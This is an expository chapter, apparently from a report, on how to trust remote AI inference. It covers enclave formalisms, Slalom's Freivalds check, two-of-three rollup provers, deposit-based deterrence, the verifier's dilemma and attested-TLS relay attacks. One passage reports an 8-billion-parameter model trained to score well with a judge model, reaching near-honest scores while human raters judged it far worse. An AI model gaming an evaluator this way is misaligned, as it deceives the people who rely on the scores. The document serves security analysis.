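Pass, Shi and Tramèr specify a secure processor in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*. Their model includes a list of the machines that have such a processor and a signing key that belongs to the manufacturer. A listed machine can install a program, which creates a new enclave with its own identifier, and can resume the enclave with an input. The processor then runs the program, updates the enclave's private memory, and returns the output with a signature. The signature covers the program, the output, and the enclave's identifier and session. The machine's owner sees the outputs but cannot see or alter anything inside the enclave.

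Writing this down forces decisions that an informal description can skip:

- whether a signature reveals which machine made it;
- whether the enclave has a clock that its owner can't change;
- whether all applications share the manufacturer's key, or each gets a fresh one;
- what leaks from the enclave, if anything.

Design decisions can change what is provable. For example, two parties may want a guarantee that neither can learn the result of a joint computation without the other learning it too. Pass and colleagues show that this is possible for any computation if both parties have secure processors with trusted clocks, but impossible in general if only one party has such a processor.

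Real processors use the same manufacturer's key for every application. Pass and colleagues prove that under this condition, universally composable computation between several parties is impossible in general if even one of them lacks a secure processor, unless the designer adds further trusted setup. In confidential inference, one party usually lacks a secure processor, since the provider has the enclave and the patient has only a laptop. They also show that if a trusted party publishes a common reference string and issues certain keys on request, one server with one enclave can securely serve many clients. Their example is a group of hospitals that want to analyse their joint records.

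It is unclear how much this impossibility should worry the patient. It arises partly because an attestation remains convincing outside the conversation that produced it, so a party can't later deny having taken part. A patient who mainly wants the right answer may not mind, and might even want such evidence. But Pass and colleagues were surprised that an enclave fell short of a trusted third party, which is a good reason to do the formal work.

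Pass and colleagues also study a much weaker enclave, called transparent, which leaks everything inside it except the manufacturer's signing key. Such an enclave can't hide a prompt, but it can still sign correct outputs. They show that it is enough to build commitments, and earlier work had used it to build zero-knowledge proofs. A designer who needs only integrity can therefore prove a theorem that assumes far less of the hardware.

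None of this shows that a chip on sale meets the specification. Pass and colleagues explicitly make no such claim, and they leave each manufacturer to say which attackers its processor resists. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) gets somewhat closer to real products. It defines an idealised enclave platform and gives machine-checked proofs that the platform has integrity, confidentiality and secure measurement. It then proves that Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor are valid versions of this platform, but only under certain assumptions about the attacker's powers. These proofs cover models of the two designs, so testing is still needed to check whether a given chip behaves like its model.

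### Slalom, a combination with a proof

Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, combine an enclave with a mathematical check and prove a theorem about the combination. They wanted a GPU's speed without having to trust the GPU. An enclave on an Intel desktop processor could evaluate 16 images a second with MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, while an ordinary GPU could evaluate 900.

Nearly all the computation in such a network is in its linear layers, which multiply the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights. The nonlinear steps between these layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, take little computation, about 1.5% of the total in VGG16, a larger image network. Slalom's enclave does the nonlinear steps itself and sends every matrix multiplication to the GPU. It must then check whether the GPU multiplied correctly, using much less computation than the multiplication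 itself takes.

The enclave checks the GPU's matrix multiplications with a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave has matrices *A* and *B*, and the GPU returns a matrix *C* that should equal *AB*. The enclave picks a random vector *s*, computes *A*(*Bs*), and compares the result with *Cs*. For *n*-by-*n* matrices this takes 3*n*² multiplications, while computing *AB* the ordinary way takes *n*³. When *n* is 4,096, the test takes about 1,365 times fewer.

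To illustrate the test, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the GPU returns (19, 22) and (43, 51), and the enclave has picked *s* = (1, 2).

1. *B* times *s* is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23).
2. *A* times that is (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
3. *C* times *s* is (19 + 44, 43 + 102) = (63, 145).

The second entries differ, so the enclave rejects the GPU's result. It would have missed this error only if the second entry of *s* had been zero, which has a one in ten chance when entries are drawn at random from ten values, including zero.

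The general bound follows from the same idea. Let *D* = *C* − *AB*. If the GPU's result is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in some row *i* and column *j*. The test passes only if *Ds* is zero everywhere, so row *i* of *D* times *s* must be zero. Suppose the enclave has picked every entry of *s* except the *j*-th. The condition is then *d* × *s*ⱼ + (a known number) = 0. Slalom does its arithmetic modulo a prime, which allows division by any nonzero number, so exactly one value of *s*ⱼ solves this equation. If the enclave draws *s*ⱼ from a set *S* of equally likely values, it picks that value with probability at most 1/|*S*|. Repeating the test *k* times with fresh vectors lowers this bound to 1/|*S*|ᵏ. For a network with *n* linear layers, adding the bounds for each layer shows that the probability of any wrong result passing is at most *n*/|*S*|ᵏ.

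Tramèr and Boneh draw from about 2²⁰ values and run the test twice, which gives an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer. For 50 layers the total is 50/2⁴⁰, or about one in 22 billion. This is far weaker than NanoZK's 10⁻³⁷, but the forger is worse off than with NanoZK because he can't test his forgeries in private, since only the enclave knows *s*. At a hundred attempts a second, roughly what Slalom manages for MobileNet, he would need about seven years to expect one success, and every failure would be visible as a rejected computation.

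Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU. Before sending an input *x*, the enclave adds a random mask *r*. The GPU returns (*x* + *r*)*W* = *xW* + *rW*, where *W* is the matrix of weights, and the enclave subtracts *rW*, which it computed in advance. If *x* is 3, *W* is 4 and *r* is 5, the GPU receives 8 and returns 32, and the enclave subtracts 20 to get 12. Each mask can be used only once, so the enclave needs a supply of them. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images as the enclave alone when it only checked integrity, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also masked the inputs.

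The theorem for a remote client begins with the words "Assuming the TEE is secure". That assumption covers many tasks, since the enclave picks *s* and keeps it secret, makes and stores the masks, does the nonlinear steps, compares the results, and runs the encrypted connection to the client. An attacker who could read its memory would know *s* and could cheat without being caught. In the example, where *s* = (1, 2), he could add 2 to one entry of the bottom row and subtract 1 from the other, giving (45, 49). The product with *s* is still 45 + 98 = 143, so the false result passes the enclave's check. An attacker who fully controlled the enclave wouldn't need to pass the check, since he could sign any answer he liked.

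Slalom extends the enclave's protection to a fast device outside it, and the theorem shows that this adds almost no risk. The defences are not layered, though, so an attacker who breaks the enclave has nothing else to beat. The guarantee is useful, but it differs from that of a robust combiner, where a second defence survives the loss of the first.

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on image networks, and it would need some changes to work with language models. In a transformer, the attention step multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt. Freivalds' test works for any two matrices, but Slalom's masks rely on weights that the enclave knows in advance. Slalom also doesn't hide the weights from the server, so it suits a provider that owns its model or runs a public one.

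### Two systems out of three

The best-developed proposals for combining proofs, enclaves and optimistic checks on equal terms come from blockchains. A rollup is a system that processes transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain and regularly reports a state root, a short digest of everybody's balances. If the main chain accepts a false root, a thief can withdraw other people's money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, set out a scheme for accepting roots in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025). It uses a zero-knowledge proof, an enclave and an optimistic check, and two of the three have to agree:

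- If the zero-knowledge proof and the enclave both support a root, it becomes final at once.
- If only one of them does, the root becomes final after seven days, and only if the optimistic dispute process also clearly favours it.

A security council, a group of people with emergency powers, may change the enclave's program immediately but must wait 30 days to change the other two.

Buterin argues that this is the only arrangement that meets his three goals. Suppose the zero-knowledge proof, the optimistic check, the enclave and the council share three votes, and accepting a root takes two. Fast finality requires the proof and the enclave to have at least two votes between them, because the others are slow. The enclave and the council together must have fewer than two, since he regards both as only partly trustworthy. The proof must also have fewer than two, because the code of zero-knowledge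 systems is still too prone to bugs. The proof and the enclave must therefore have one vote each. The council can't have any, so the third vote goes to the optimistic check.

A false root gets through if at least two of the three systems fail. Assume that they fail independently, each with probability *p*. There are then three ways for exactly two to fail, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³. The total is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, the 0.03% in the table of rules above, which is roughly 34 times lower than the failure probability of a single system. The advantage shrinks as *p* rises and disappears at *p* = 0.5, above which a single system is safer.

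Independence matters more here than when every check must accept. Without it, three systems that each fail 1% of the time could let a false root through as often as 1.5% of the time, if their failures always came in pairs. But no false root gets through while at least two systems work, and this holds without any assumption about probability. This is a (2, 3)-robust combiner. The same threshold protects availability, since one dead system can't block an honest root.

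Buterin favors mixing technologies because he thinks bugs in different kinds of system are less likely to coincide. With two zero-knowledge systems, an attacker might find a flaw in one and keep it secret until he found a flaw in the other, especially if the two shared code. Buterin even accepts pairing a zero-knowledge system with an optimistic check that settles disputes using a second zero-knowledge system. An attacker would then need the first system to accept a false proof and the second to fail to produce a true one, which Buterin considers much less likely than both accepting false proofs.

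Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, compares a rollup that relies on its proof system alone with one where six of eight council members can overrule it. He gives each member an independent 10% chance of being compromised or unavailable, but warns that real members could all fail together. In this model the council is worth keeping unless the proof system's chance of failure is below about 0.0024%. A two-of-three system with *p* = 0.01 has a 0.03% chance of failure, about twelve times that threshold. It would do better without a council only if each part had a *p* below about 0.28%.

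Advocates sometimes overstate what the two-of-three rule guarantees. The *Working Group to Accelerate L2 Multiproving*, which wants all large rollups to use several proof systems, says the approach requires "at least one" correct implementation. That is enough if every system must accept a result. But under the two-of-three rule, which the group also promotes, two broken systems can outvote the correct one.

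Combining systems can also reveal errors, a benefit the formula leaves out. If two systems support different roots for the same transactions, everyone can see that at least one of them is wrong. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), a rating scheme for rollups, allows a security council to step in immediately in such cases, even at the highest rating. The rollup Polygon zkEVM enters an emergency mode if somebody submits two valid proofs with different results for the same transactions.

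### Base's Azul upgrade

Base, a large rollup started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has adopted a related design in an upgrade called Azul. Base's *Proof System* describes how it works. Normally, an enclave on Amazon's servers re-executes a batch of transactions and signs the resulting root, and a program called the proposer submits it to Ethereum. Anyone may then add a zero-knowledge proof that supports the same root, or use one to dispute a false root. The waiting time depends on which proofs are present:

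| Proofs supporting the root | Waiting time in the original design |
|---|---|
| Enclave only | 7 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof only | 7 days |
| Both | 1 day |

A later upgrade cut the seven days to five, according to Base, and left the one-day wait unchanged.

In Azul, one proof can finalise a result if nobody successfully disputes it in time, and a second proof only shortens the wait. The proposer normally doesn't use zero-knowledge provers, so an ordinary root has an enclave's signature and a five-day period for objections. A thief with an accepted enclave key could submit a false root and would succeed unless someone produced a zero-knowledge proof against it within five days. Base tries to make sure someone does by running its own challenger and letting a successful challenger collect the enclave operator's deposit.

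A false enclave-only root fails even when the enclave is completely broken, if the zero-knowledge system is sound and at least one challenger is watching, can produce a proof and can get it onto Ethereum in time. This protection is layered, because a thief has to beat both the enclave and the challengers, but it relies on people and money as well as mathematics. Base may later have its proposer supply both proofs from the start. If the rules also made both compulsory, a thief would have to defeat both technologies whether or not anyone was watching.

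A rollup can wait for a root to become final because it holds withdrawals back until then. The patient reads her answer at once, so the rule in Buterin's scheme that matters to her is that a result is final immediately when a proof and an enclave agree.

### What such a theorem would cover for inference

The pieces above are enough to state a theorem for a simple combined service. Suppose the provider runs the model inside an enclave, which signs the prompt, the answer and the commitment to the weights. The provider also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces this answer on this prompt. The patient's software accepts the answer only if both the signature and the proof are valid. Then a wrong answer passes only if both the enclave and the proof system fail. If the proof's soundness error is 10⁻³⁷, a thief who fully controls the enclave has at most a 10⁻³⁷ chance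 of getting a wrong answer accepted.

This is a guarantee in the full sense, but it covers only one statement, about one commitment, one prompt and one answer. It doesn't cover whether the committed model is the advertised one or whether that model gives good medical advice. It also doesn't cover the patient's privacy, which still depends on the enclave. The provider must also generate the proof inside the enclave, because the trace reveals the prompt.

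The theorem also assumes that the combiner, the program that joins the candidates, is correct, although Harnik and colleagues' definition allows for broken candidates. In this service the combiner is the patient's own software, and a bug that made it skip a check or compare the wrong prompt could defeat both layers. Azul has a similar component, an Ethereum contract called AggregateVerifier, which collects the verdicts and determines whether a root stands. A flaw in that contract could let a false root through even if the enclave and the zero-knowledge system were both sound.

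## The case that a combination only raises the price of attack

A thief who can't forge a proof can still bribe the programmer who maintains the software that checks it. People who take the economic view accept theorems like the one for the service with an enclave and a proof, but they point out that an attacker who spends enough can make any assumption behind the theorem false, such as correct code or an intact chip. They therefore judge a combined system by whether an attack costs more than it yields.

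### Work factor and attack trees

This idea dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described the "work factor", a principle from physical security that compares the resources needed to get around a defence with those the attacker has. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. This may be enough against someone who types guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second can try them all in under half a second.

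Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the work factor principle applies "only imperfectly" to computers. Systematic effort can't defeat some mechanisms, so an attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming error, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take. Proof systems have this problem because nobody can say with much confidence how much work it takes to find a bug in the verifier, even though the work needed to forge a proof by trial and error can be calculated.

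Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) gives a method for adding up such costs. The attacker's goal, such as opening a safe, is the root of a tree, and the branches are ways of reaching it. The attacker pays for only the cheapest branch where any one is enough, and for all the branches he needs where several must be combined. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes hiring thugs to threaten him, which costs $60,000.

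Such a tree can represent the rules for combining verdicts. Suppose, with invented prices, that it costs $40,000 to break the enclave, $15,000 to buy the committee, and $200,000 to find a usable bug in the proof's verifier, and that no single purchase defeats two checks. If all three checks must accept, getting a false answer accepted costs $255,000. If two of the three are enough, it costs $55,000, and if any one is enough, $15,000. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal in the economic view, as it does in the theorems.

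The two views differ more on the value of a very strong layer. Schneier drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, and found that planting spying software on the victim's computer was much easier than breaking the encryption, so doubling the key length hardly mattered. Similarly, cutting a proof's error from 10⁻³⁷ to 10⁻⁵⁰ wouldn't raise the price of a false answer, because no sensible attacker would try to forge the proof at either level.

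This is a good argument against judging a system by its strongest part, but a sound proof is still useful because it blocks one branch of attack for every attacker, however rich. The economic view offers no better way to do that. The prices of attacking through the other branches are mostly guesses, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned.

### An enclave backed by spot checks

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* is a clear example of a combination built on economic reasoning. Its designers, at a company called DGrid AI, treat the enclave as fast but fallible, and add two slower checks behind it:

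1. The user encrypts her prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave runs the model and signs hashes of the prompt and the answer.
2. Her software checks the signature and provisionally accepts the answer, after about half a second.
3. A random draw that anyone can verify selects about 1% of batches of answers. For each selected batch, the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof for one randomly chosen answer, and it loses its deposit if the proof fails.
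4. The other batches stay open to challenge. A watcher, or "fisherman", can post a bond and start a dispute, which the two sides narrow down step by step, as in TAO.

The spot checks and the fishermen may still catch an attacker who has stolen an enclave's signing key, so he pays to break the enclave and also risks the deposit. But he pays for the break-in only once and can spread that cost over every false answer he sells.

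For ordinary model substitution, the cost of the break-in alone is large compared with the savings. The designers price a model with 70 billion parameters at $0.90 per million tokens and one with 8 billion at $0.10, so substituting the small model saves 0.08 cents on an answer of 1,000 tokens. If breaking an enclave costs $40,000, an invented figure, the provider would need 50 million false answers to recover that cost.

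The designers report that the system keeps 99% of the throughput of a centralised service, answers in 0.8 seconds on average, and costs about $0.07 per query. They compare this with more than 1,200 seconds and about $45 for a full proof of every answer. The results for their own system all come from simulations. For example, they modelled the enclave's slowdown from NVIDIA's published figures.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The $0.07 covers publishing the data and checking the enclave's signature, but not the spot-check proofs. If 1% of answers needed a proof at $45 each, the average cost would rise by 45 cents and, by the paper's formula, the average delay would rise by 12 seconds (1% of 1,200). Proving one answer in each selected batch of 100 would add about half a cent and 0.12 seconds, which is much closer to the reported results, but it would check one hundredth as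 many answers. On these numbers, the design cannot both keep the low cost and give each answer a 1% chance of being checked.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* reports one attack experiment, against a rival scheme in which a small judge model scores the quality of answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to score well with the judge got 0.89, against 0.91 for the honest 70-billion-parameter model, although human raters gave it 0.52 against 0.88. This is a good reason not to rely on such a judge, but it does not test the paper's own scheme, whose case against a cheating provider with a broken enclave rests on a calculation.

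### How large a deposit deters cheating

The calculation uses the chance of detection *P*, the provider's gain from cheating *G*, and the deposit it loses if caught, *L*. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − *P*)*G* < *P* × *L*,

which means that *L* must be greater than *G*(1 − *P*)/*P*. If *P* is 0.01, the deposit must exceed 99 times the gain.

But the printed algorithm checks only one random answer in each selected batch. The paper gives no batch size, but if a batch holds 100 answers, a single false answer has a 1% chance of being in a selected batch and then a 1% chance of being checked. *P* is therefore 0.0001, and the deposit must exceed 9,999 times the gain. The algorithm also opens the challenge period only for batches that were not selected, so the fishermen could not challenge a false answer in a selected batch where the check fell on an honest one. This restriction looks like a mistake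 and would be easy to fix.

| Gain from one false answer | Deposit needed if *P* = 0.01 | Deposit needed if *P* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0008 (a cheaper model) | $0.08 | $8 |
| $20 | $1,980 | $199,980 |
| $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,999,000 |

The economic view is strongest in the first row. A deposit of about $8 makes it unprofitable to secretly substitute a cheaper model on one answer, even when checks are very rare. The provider also gains little by cheating on more answers in the same batch, because its chance of being caught grows along with its gain. If *k* of the 100 answers are false and each gains *g*, the deposit must exceed (10,000 − *k*)*g*, which is 9,900*g* when all 100 are false.

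The designers suggest matching the checks to the value at stake, with none for a one-cent query and a proof every time for a $1,000 trade. That makes sense if the user knows what her answer is worth to an attacker. But the provider must prove the specific answer used for the trade, because proving one answer from every batch of 100 would give a *P* of only 0.01. If the provider proves every valuable answer, the user relies on the proof's guarantee and pays its full price, as she would with proofs alone.

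The deposit must also be large enough to deter a burst of cheating before the first penalty arrives. A proof takes 20 minutes or more, and a busy provider might finish 100 batches in that time. If it falsifies every answer, it sells 10,000 false answers and saves $8. It has a 1% chance of being caught in each batch, so its chance of being caught within 100 batches is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If its deposit is $8, its expected loss is about $5, so cheating is profitable.

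The simple condition considers each answer separately. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) study what happens when one deposit backs thousands of answers and each penalty takes only part of it. If the penalty is 20% of whatever remains, a provider with $100 loses $20 the first time, $16 the second and $12.80 the third, but still saves the same amount on each false answer. A deposit that was just large enough at the start soon becomes too small.

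The size of this gap depends on how long the provider expects to stay. In an example from Shang and colleagues, with a 1% audit rate and 20% penalties, a provider that discounts future income by 5% a day, mostly because it may leave, must start with a deposit 3.8% larger than the simple condition requires. At 0.1% a day, the same formula gives a deposit about three times what the simple condition requires. Shang and colleagues also estimate that constant cheating would raise profits by 1.5% to 8% in three existing designs, including VeriLLM. Those estimates are doubtful because they use a formula for a deposit that is only just large enough, and the deposits Shang and colleagues report seem to be larger.

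Taking the whole deposit at the first offence closes the gap, but it also punishes honest providers when audits make mistakes. Suppose a provider answers 10,000 prompts a day, the system audits 1% of them, and one audit in 1,000 gives a false positive because of rounding differences. An honest provider would lose its whole deposit about once every ten days. Shang and colleagues propose more audits after suspicious behaviour, larger penalties for providers with bad records, and a delay before a departing provider can withdraw its deposit. In a deliberately harsh simulation, these measures reduced the extra profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. With stiffer penalties, the extra profit fell to zero or below.

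### Who checks when nobody cheats

Fishermen could make the required deposit much smaller. If they had a 50% chance of catching any false answer, a deposit about equal to the gain from cheating would be enough, even with hardly any spot checks. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* assumes that at least one honest fisherman is watching, which makes detection nearly certain. But even if he could read an encrypted prompt, he would need a reason to spend money on checking.

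If providers are honest, a checker spends money on computation and earns nothing, so she stops checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) credits the name to Luu and colleagues, who noticed that cryptocurrency miners lose time in the race for the next reward when they check other people's work.

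*opML* (2024), a design for optimistic checks of machine learning, models the dilemma as a game between a provider and a checker. Suppose a check costs a tenth of a cent, a successful challenge earns the checker $1, and an unchallenged false answer costs the checker nothing. Checking is then profitable only if the provider cheats more than once in 1,000 answers. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior, the provider cheats once in 1,000 answers on average.

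How often the checker checks depends on what the provider could gain or lose by cheating. If cheating gains it 10 cents and it has a $10 deposit, she checks about 1% of answers. If the deposit rises to $100 and her reward stays at $1, she checks only about 0.1%, because a larger penalty means less checking is needed to keep the provider indifferent between cheating and being honest. The provider still cheats as often as before. To reduce the cheating, the system has to raise her reward or make checking cheaper. If she received half of a $100 deposit, cheating would fall to one answer in 50,000.

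Penalties can make cheating rare but would not eliminate it, because checking pays less as cheating becomes rarer. *It Takes Two* (2024) states a theorem that no payment scheme based on simple yes-or-no reports can produce a stable outcome in which the provider is always honest and the checkers always check.

Adding more checkers is of limited help because the same lack of pay discourages all of them. *opML* notes that if each of ten checkers has an independent 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest, but an honest checker who has stopped checking protects nobody. The zero-knowledge spot checks in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* avoid this problem because the provider has to produce the proof and a program verifies it. This sets a minimum chance of detection that doesn't depend on volunteers, although it may be only 0.0001.

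#### Proposed remedies

*opML* proposes an "attention challenge". Before revealing an answer, the provider publishes a hash of the answer combined with its own blockchain address. Each checker computes the answer herself and hashes it with her own address. If her hash is below a set threshold, she must respond or pay a fine. She can't find out whether she must respond without running the model or getting the answer from someone else. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that she must respond, multiplied by the fine, is greater than the cost of running the model. If a run costs a tenth of a cent and the chance is one in 1,000, the fine must be slightly more than $1. *opML* estimates the extra cost at about $0.002 per request.

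This remedy works only if every honest machine produces exactly the same output, since one different token changes the hash. *opML* uses arithmetic that gives identical results on all machines but slightly reduces accuracy. The provider also has to wait to publish the answer until the checkers have had time to respond. One checker could still run the model and sell the answer to the others, who would then respond correctly without checking anything.

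Another approach is to hide which requests are checks. According to *VeriLLM*, its nodes can't tell whether a request comes from a real user or is meant to verify another node's work, so a lazy node can't be careless only when checking. This works as long as nobody, including whoever assigns the work, tells the nodes which requests are checks.

*It Takes Two* proposes peer prediction, which pays checkers partly by comparing their reports with one another. A checker can then earn money from careful work even if no provider has cheated. Standard versions need a good estimate of how often cheating occurs, and one common way of scoring the reports fails as that rate approaches zero. Two checkers could also agree to approve everything without looking, so a payment scheme has to make such agreements unprofitable.

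A network can also fund audits directly. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), the network withholds some of each worker's pay and confiscates it if an audit catches the worker cheating. Suppose cheating saves half the payment for a job, audits catch 90% of the false results they examine, and the network withholds a week's pay. To deter cheating, it then needs to audit each worker 0.5/(0.9 × 7) ≈ 0.08 times a day, or once every 12 to 13 days. This rate doesn't depend on how many jobs a worker does, because a busier worker has more pay to lose. Auditing is therefore cheap for a busy network, but someone still has to make sure the auditors do their work. False alarms are costly here too, and the paper treats reducing them as a main engineering goal.

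### Where deterrence ends

The calculation for *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* assumes that a worker gains less from cheating on a job than it earns from the job. That is reasonable if the worker only wants to save on computing. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* makes a similar assumption, counting the cheater's gain as the user's fee minus the cost of running the cheaper model. An earlier proposal for Ethereum, *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016), assumes that participants try to maximise their earnings from taking part.

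Some attackers have motives outside the system. Schneier advises matching an attack tree to the likely attackers, because organised criminals may accept the risk of prison and terrorists may be willing to die. A provider might falsify an answer to a patient to harm her, or because someone else has paid it to. If the attacker values the false answer more than the deposit, losing the deposit is only part of the cost of the attack.

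Very large gains cause the same problem even when the attacker wants only money. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes another layered design, in which a committee re-runs disputed prompts inside enclaves and votes on whether the output matches exactly. The paper justifies the deposits with the same inequality, where *G* is the greatest possible benefit from cheating. But it also recommends the system for settling prediction markets (where people bet on events) and for controlling trading bots. If $2 million in bets depends on one ruling and the chance of detection is 1%, the deposit must exceed $198 million. If the chance of detection is 50%, the deposit must still exceed $2 million, and the system may have no record of how much people have bet elsewhere on the same ruling.

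Bribery changes both the chance of detection and the price of an attack. Suppose a provider has deposited $10,000 and a fisherman who successfully challenges a false answer gets half of it. If only one fisherman has noticed the false answer, any bribe between $5,000 and $10,000 leaves both of them better off than a challenge would. Bribery is harder in an open network, because the provider has to pay off everyone who might notice, including people who join only to collect a bribe.

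When the provider expects to be caught, it can also challenge itself from a second account and get $5,000 of its deposit back. Systems can limit this by burning part of the confiscated money so that nobody receives it, but that leaves less to pay fishermen for watching.

A committee gives a briber a clear target. EigenAI assumes that honest participants hold at least two thirds of the deposited money. If colluding members get a false result approved, Alves and colleagues rely on a "social fork", in which participants agree to penalise the colluders and restore the correct result. The threat of losing their deposits may well discourage members from taking bribes, but a fork can't undo a trade that a bot has already made with somebody outside the system.

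Leaks are even harder to deter. Checks on the answer can't detect a provider that only reads the patient's prompt, so *P* is zero and no deposit is large enough to satisfy the inequality. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea, "compromise recording", in which a system reliably reveals a break-in instead of preventing it. They noted that this can work for a military plan, which the owner can replace once he knows somebody has seen it. It wouldn't help the patient, because she can't replace her medical history and would probably never learn that the provider had read it.

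### When a bounded loss is enough

Many buyers don't need a guarantee for every answer. Suppose a company uses a model to sort a million customer messages, and each wrong label costs it one cent. It can't lose more than $10,000, and a provider that mislabels a few messages to save money does little harm. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* estimates that a proof costs $45, so proving every answer would cost $45 million. A small deposit and occasional checks are a better choice for this company, which can treat the remaining risk as an ordinary business cost.

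In EigenAI, challengers and verifiers get shares of a confiscated deposit, and the rest may be burned or go to a common treasury. Alves and colleagues don't mention any payment to the user who received the false answer. So the deposit discourages cheating but doesn't insure the user against it. A buyer who wants to limit her losses needs a separate promise of compensation, backed by enough money to pay it.

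The inequality also compares the deposit with the cheater's gain, which may have little to do with the victim's loss. A provider that answers the patient with a cheaper model saves less than a tenth of a cent, and a deposit of a few dollars may deter it from doing so on purpose. If it loads the wrong model by accident, the deposit only gives it a reason to be careful, and the harm from one wrong dose could far exceed anything the provider stood to gain or lose.

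## The case that added layers can weaken a system

Suppose the patient sends her prompt to seven machines instead of one, so that they can check one another's answers. An attacker who wants to forge an answer now has to corrupt several machines, but one who wants to read her list of medicines has seven machines to try. Sceptics of layered designs say this is typical, because every layer adds operators, code and keys, any of which may give an attacker an opening that a simpler system would not have.

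### More leaks and more outages

Suppose each of *k* parties sees the unencrypted prompt and leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that none of them leaks it is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For seven parties at 1% each, that is about 6.8%.

The same formula gives the downtime of a service that needs every layer to respond. If each of three layers is down 1% of the time, the service is down about 3% of the time, or about 11 days a year, compared with fewer than four for a single layer.

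The next table assumes that each layer accepts 1% of forgeries, leaks 1% of prompts and is down 1% of the time, that every layer sees the prompt, and that all failures are independent.

| Required layers | Forgeries that pass | Prompts that leak | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 6.8% | 6.8% |

If the layers always failed together, every cell would be 1%, and the extra layers would neither help nor hurt. However the layers' failures depend on one another, the chance that a forgery passes is at most what it would be with the strongest check alone, and the chance of a leak is at least that of the party most likely to leak.

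Deliberate attacks have the same asymmetry. At the invented prices in the previous section, a forger must spend $255,000 to beat all three checks, but someone who only wants to stop the service can disable whichever layer is easiest.

The leak formula counts parties that can read the prompt, and not every layer adds one. If the patient checks a zero-knowledge proof on her own laptop, nobody new sees her prompt. In Slalom, the GPU receives only masked numbers. But a provider that rents extra machines to generate its proofs adds readers, because the trace reveals the prompt.

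### Hostile code behind a valid attestation

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so that only the participants' devices can read them. Its owner, Meta, built a system called Private Processing to run AI features, such as message summaries, in enclaves on its servers. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

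One flaw was that the enclave loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run their own code inside the enclave and log every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Another flaw could have let a hostile host machine read the enclave's memory, again with a valid attestation. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, including these two, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones.

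The audit supports the sceptics' point about false confidence, since a valid signature could have hidden hostile code. It doesn't show that the enclave was worse than an ordinary server, where the same insider could have read the messages much more easily.

False confidence can do harm even when a layer works. If an enclave halves the chance of a leak, but people trust it enough to type in three times as many secrets, the expected number of leaked secrets rises by half. How strongly users respond this way has to be measured.

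### Genuine attestation, wrong machine

Before the patient's software sends her prompt, it must verify that a genuine enclave is running the approved program and that its encrypted connection ends inside that enclave. Attestation establishes the first fact, and TLS sets up the connection. Protocols that combine attestation and TLS are called attested TLS. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues stress in *Separate but Together* that such a protocol must guarantee that the connection ends inside the enclave.

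*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, both of which replace the usual server certificate with attestation evidence. The evidence shows which program the server is running but, unlike a certificate, not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the client to a different server that runs the approved program. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that somebody can physically attack.

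In a relay attack, the evidence comes from the intended enclave, but the client's connection ends at the attacker's machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven ways to bind the evidence to the connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys. Four use a single value, such as the server's public key or a fresh random number from the client, and three use combinations. The paper models each one in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. None of the seven tied the evidence firmly to the keys that later encrypt the user's data.

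Slides by Sardar (2026) show that if the attestation evidence covers only a random number from the client, the attacker only needs to intercept the connection between the client and a genuine enclave. If the evidence covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the enclave. In both cases, the client verifies a genuine enclave but then encrypts its prompts to the attacker.

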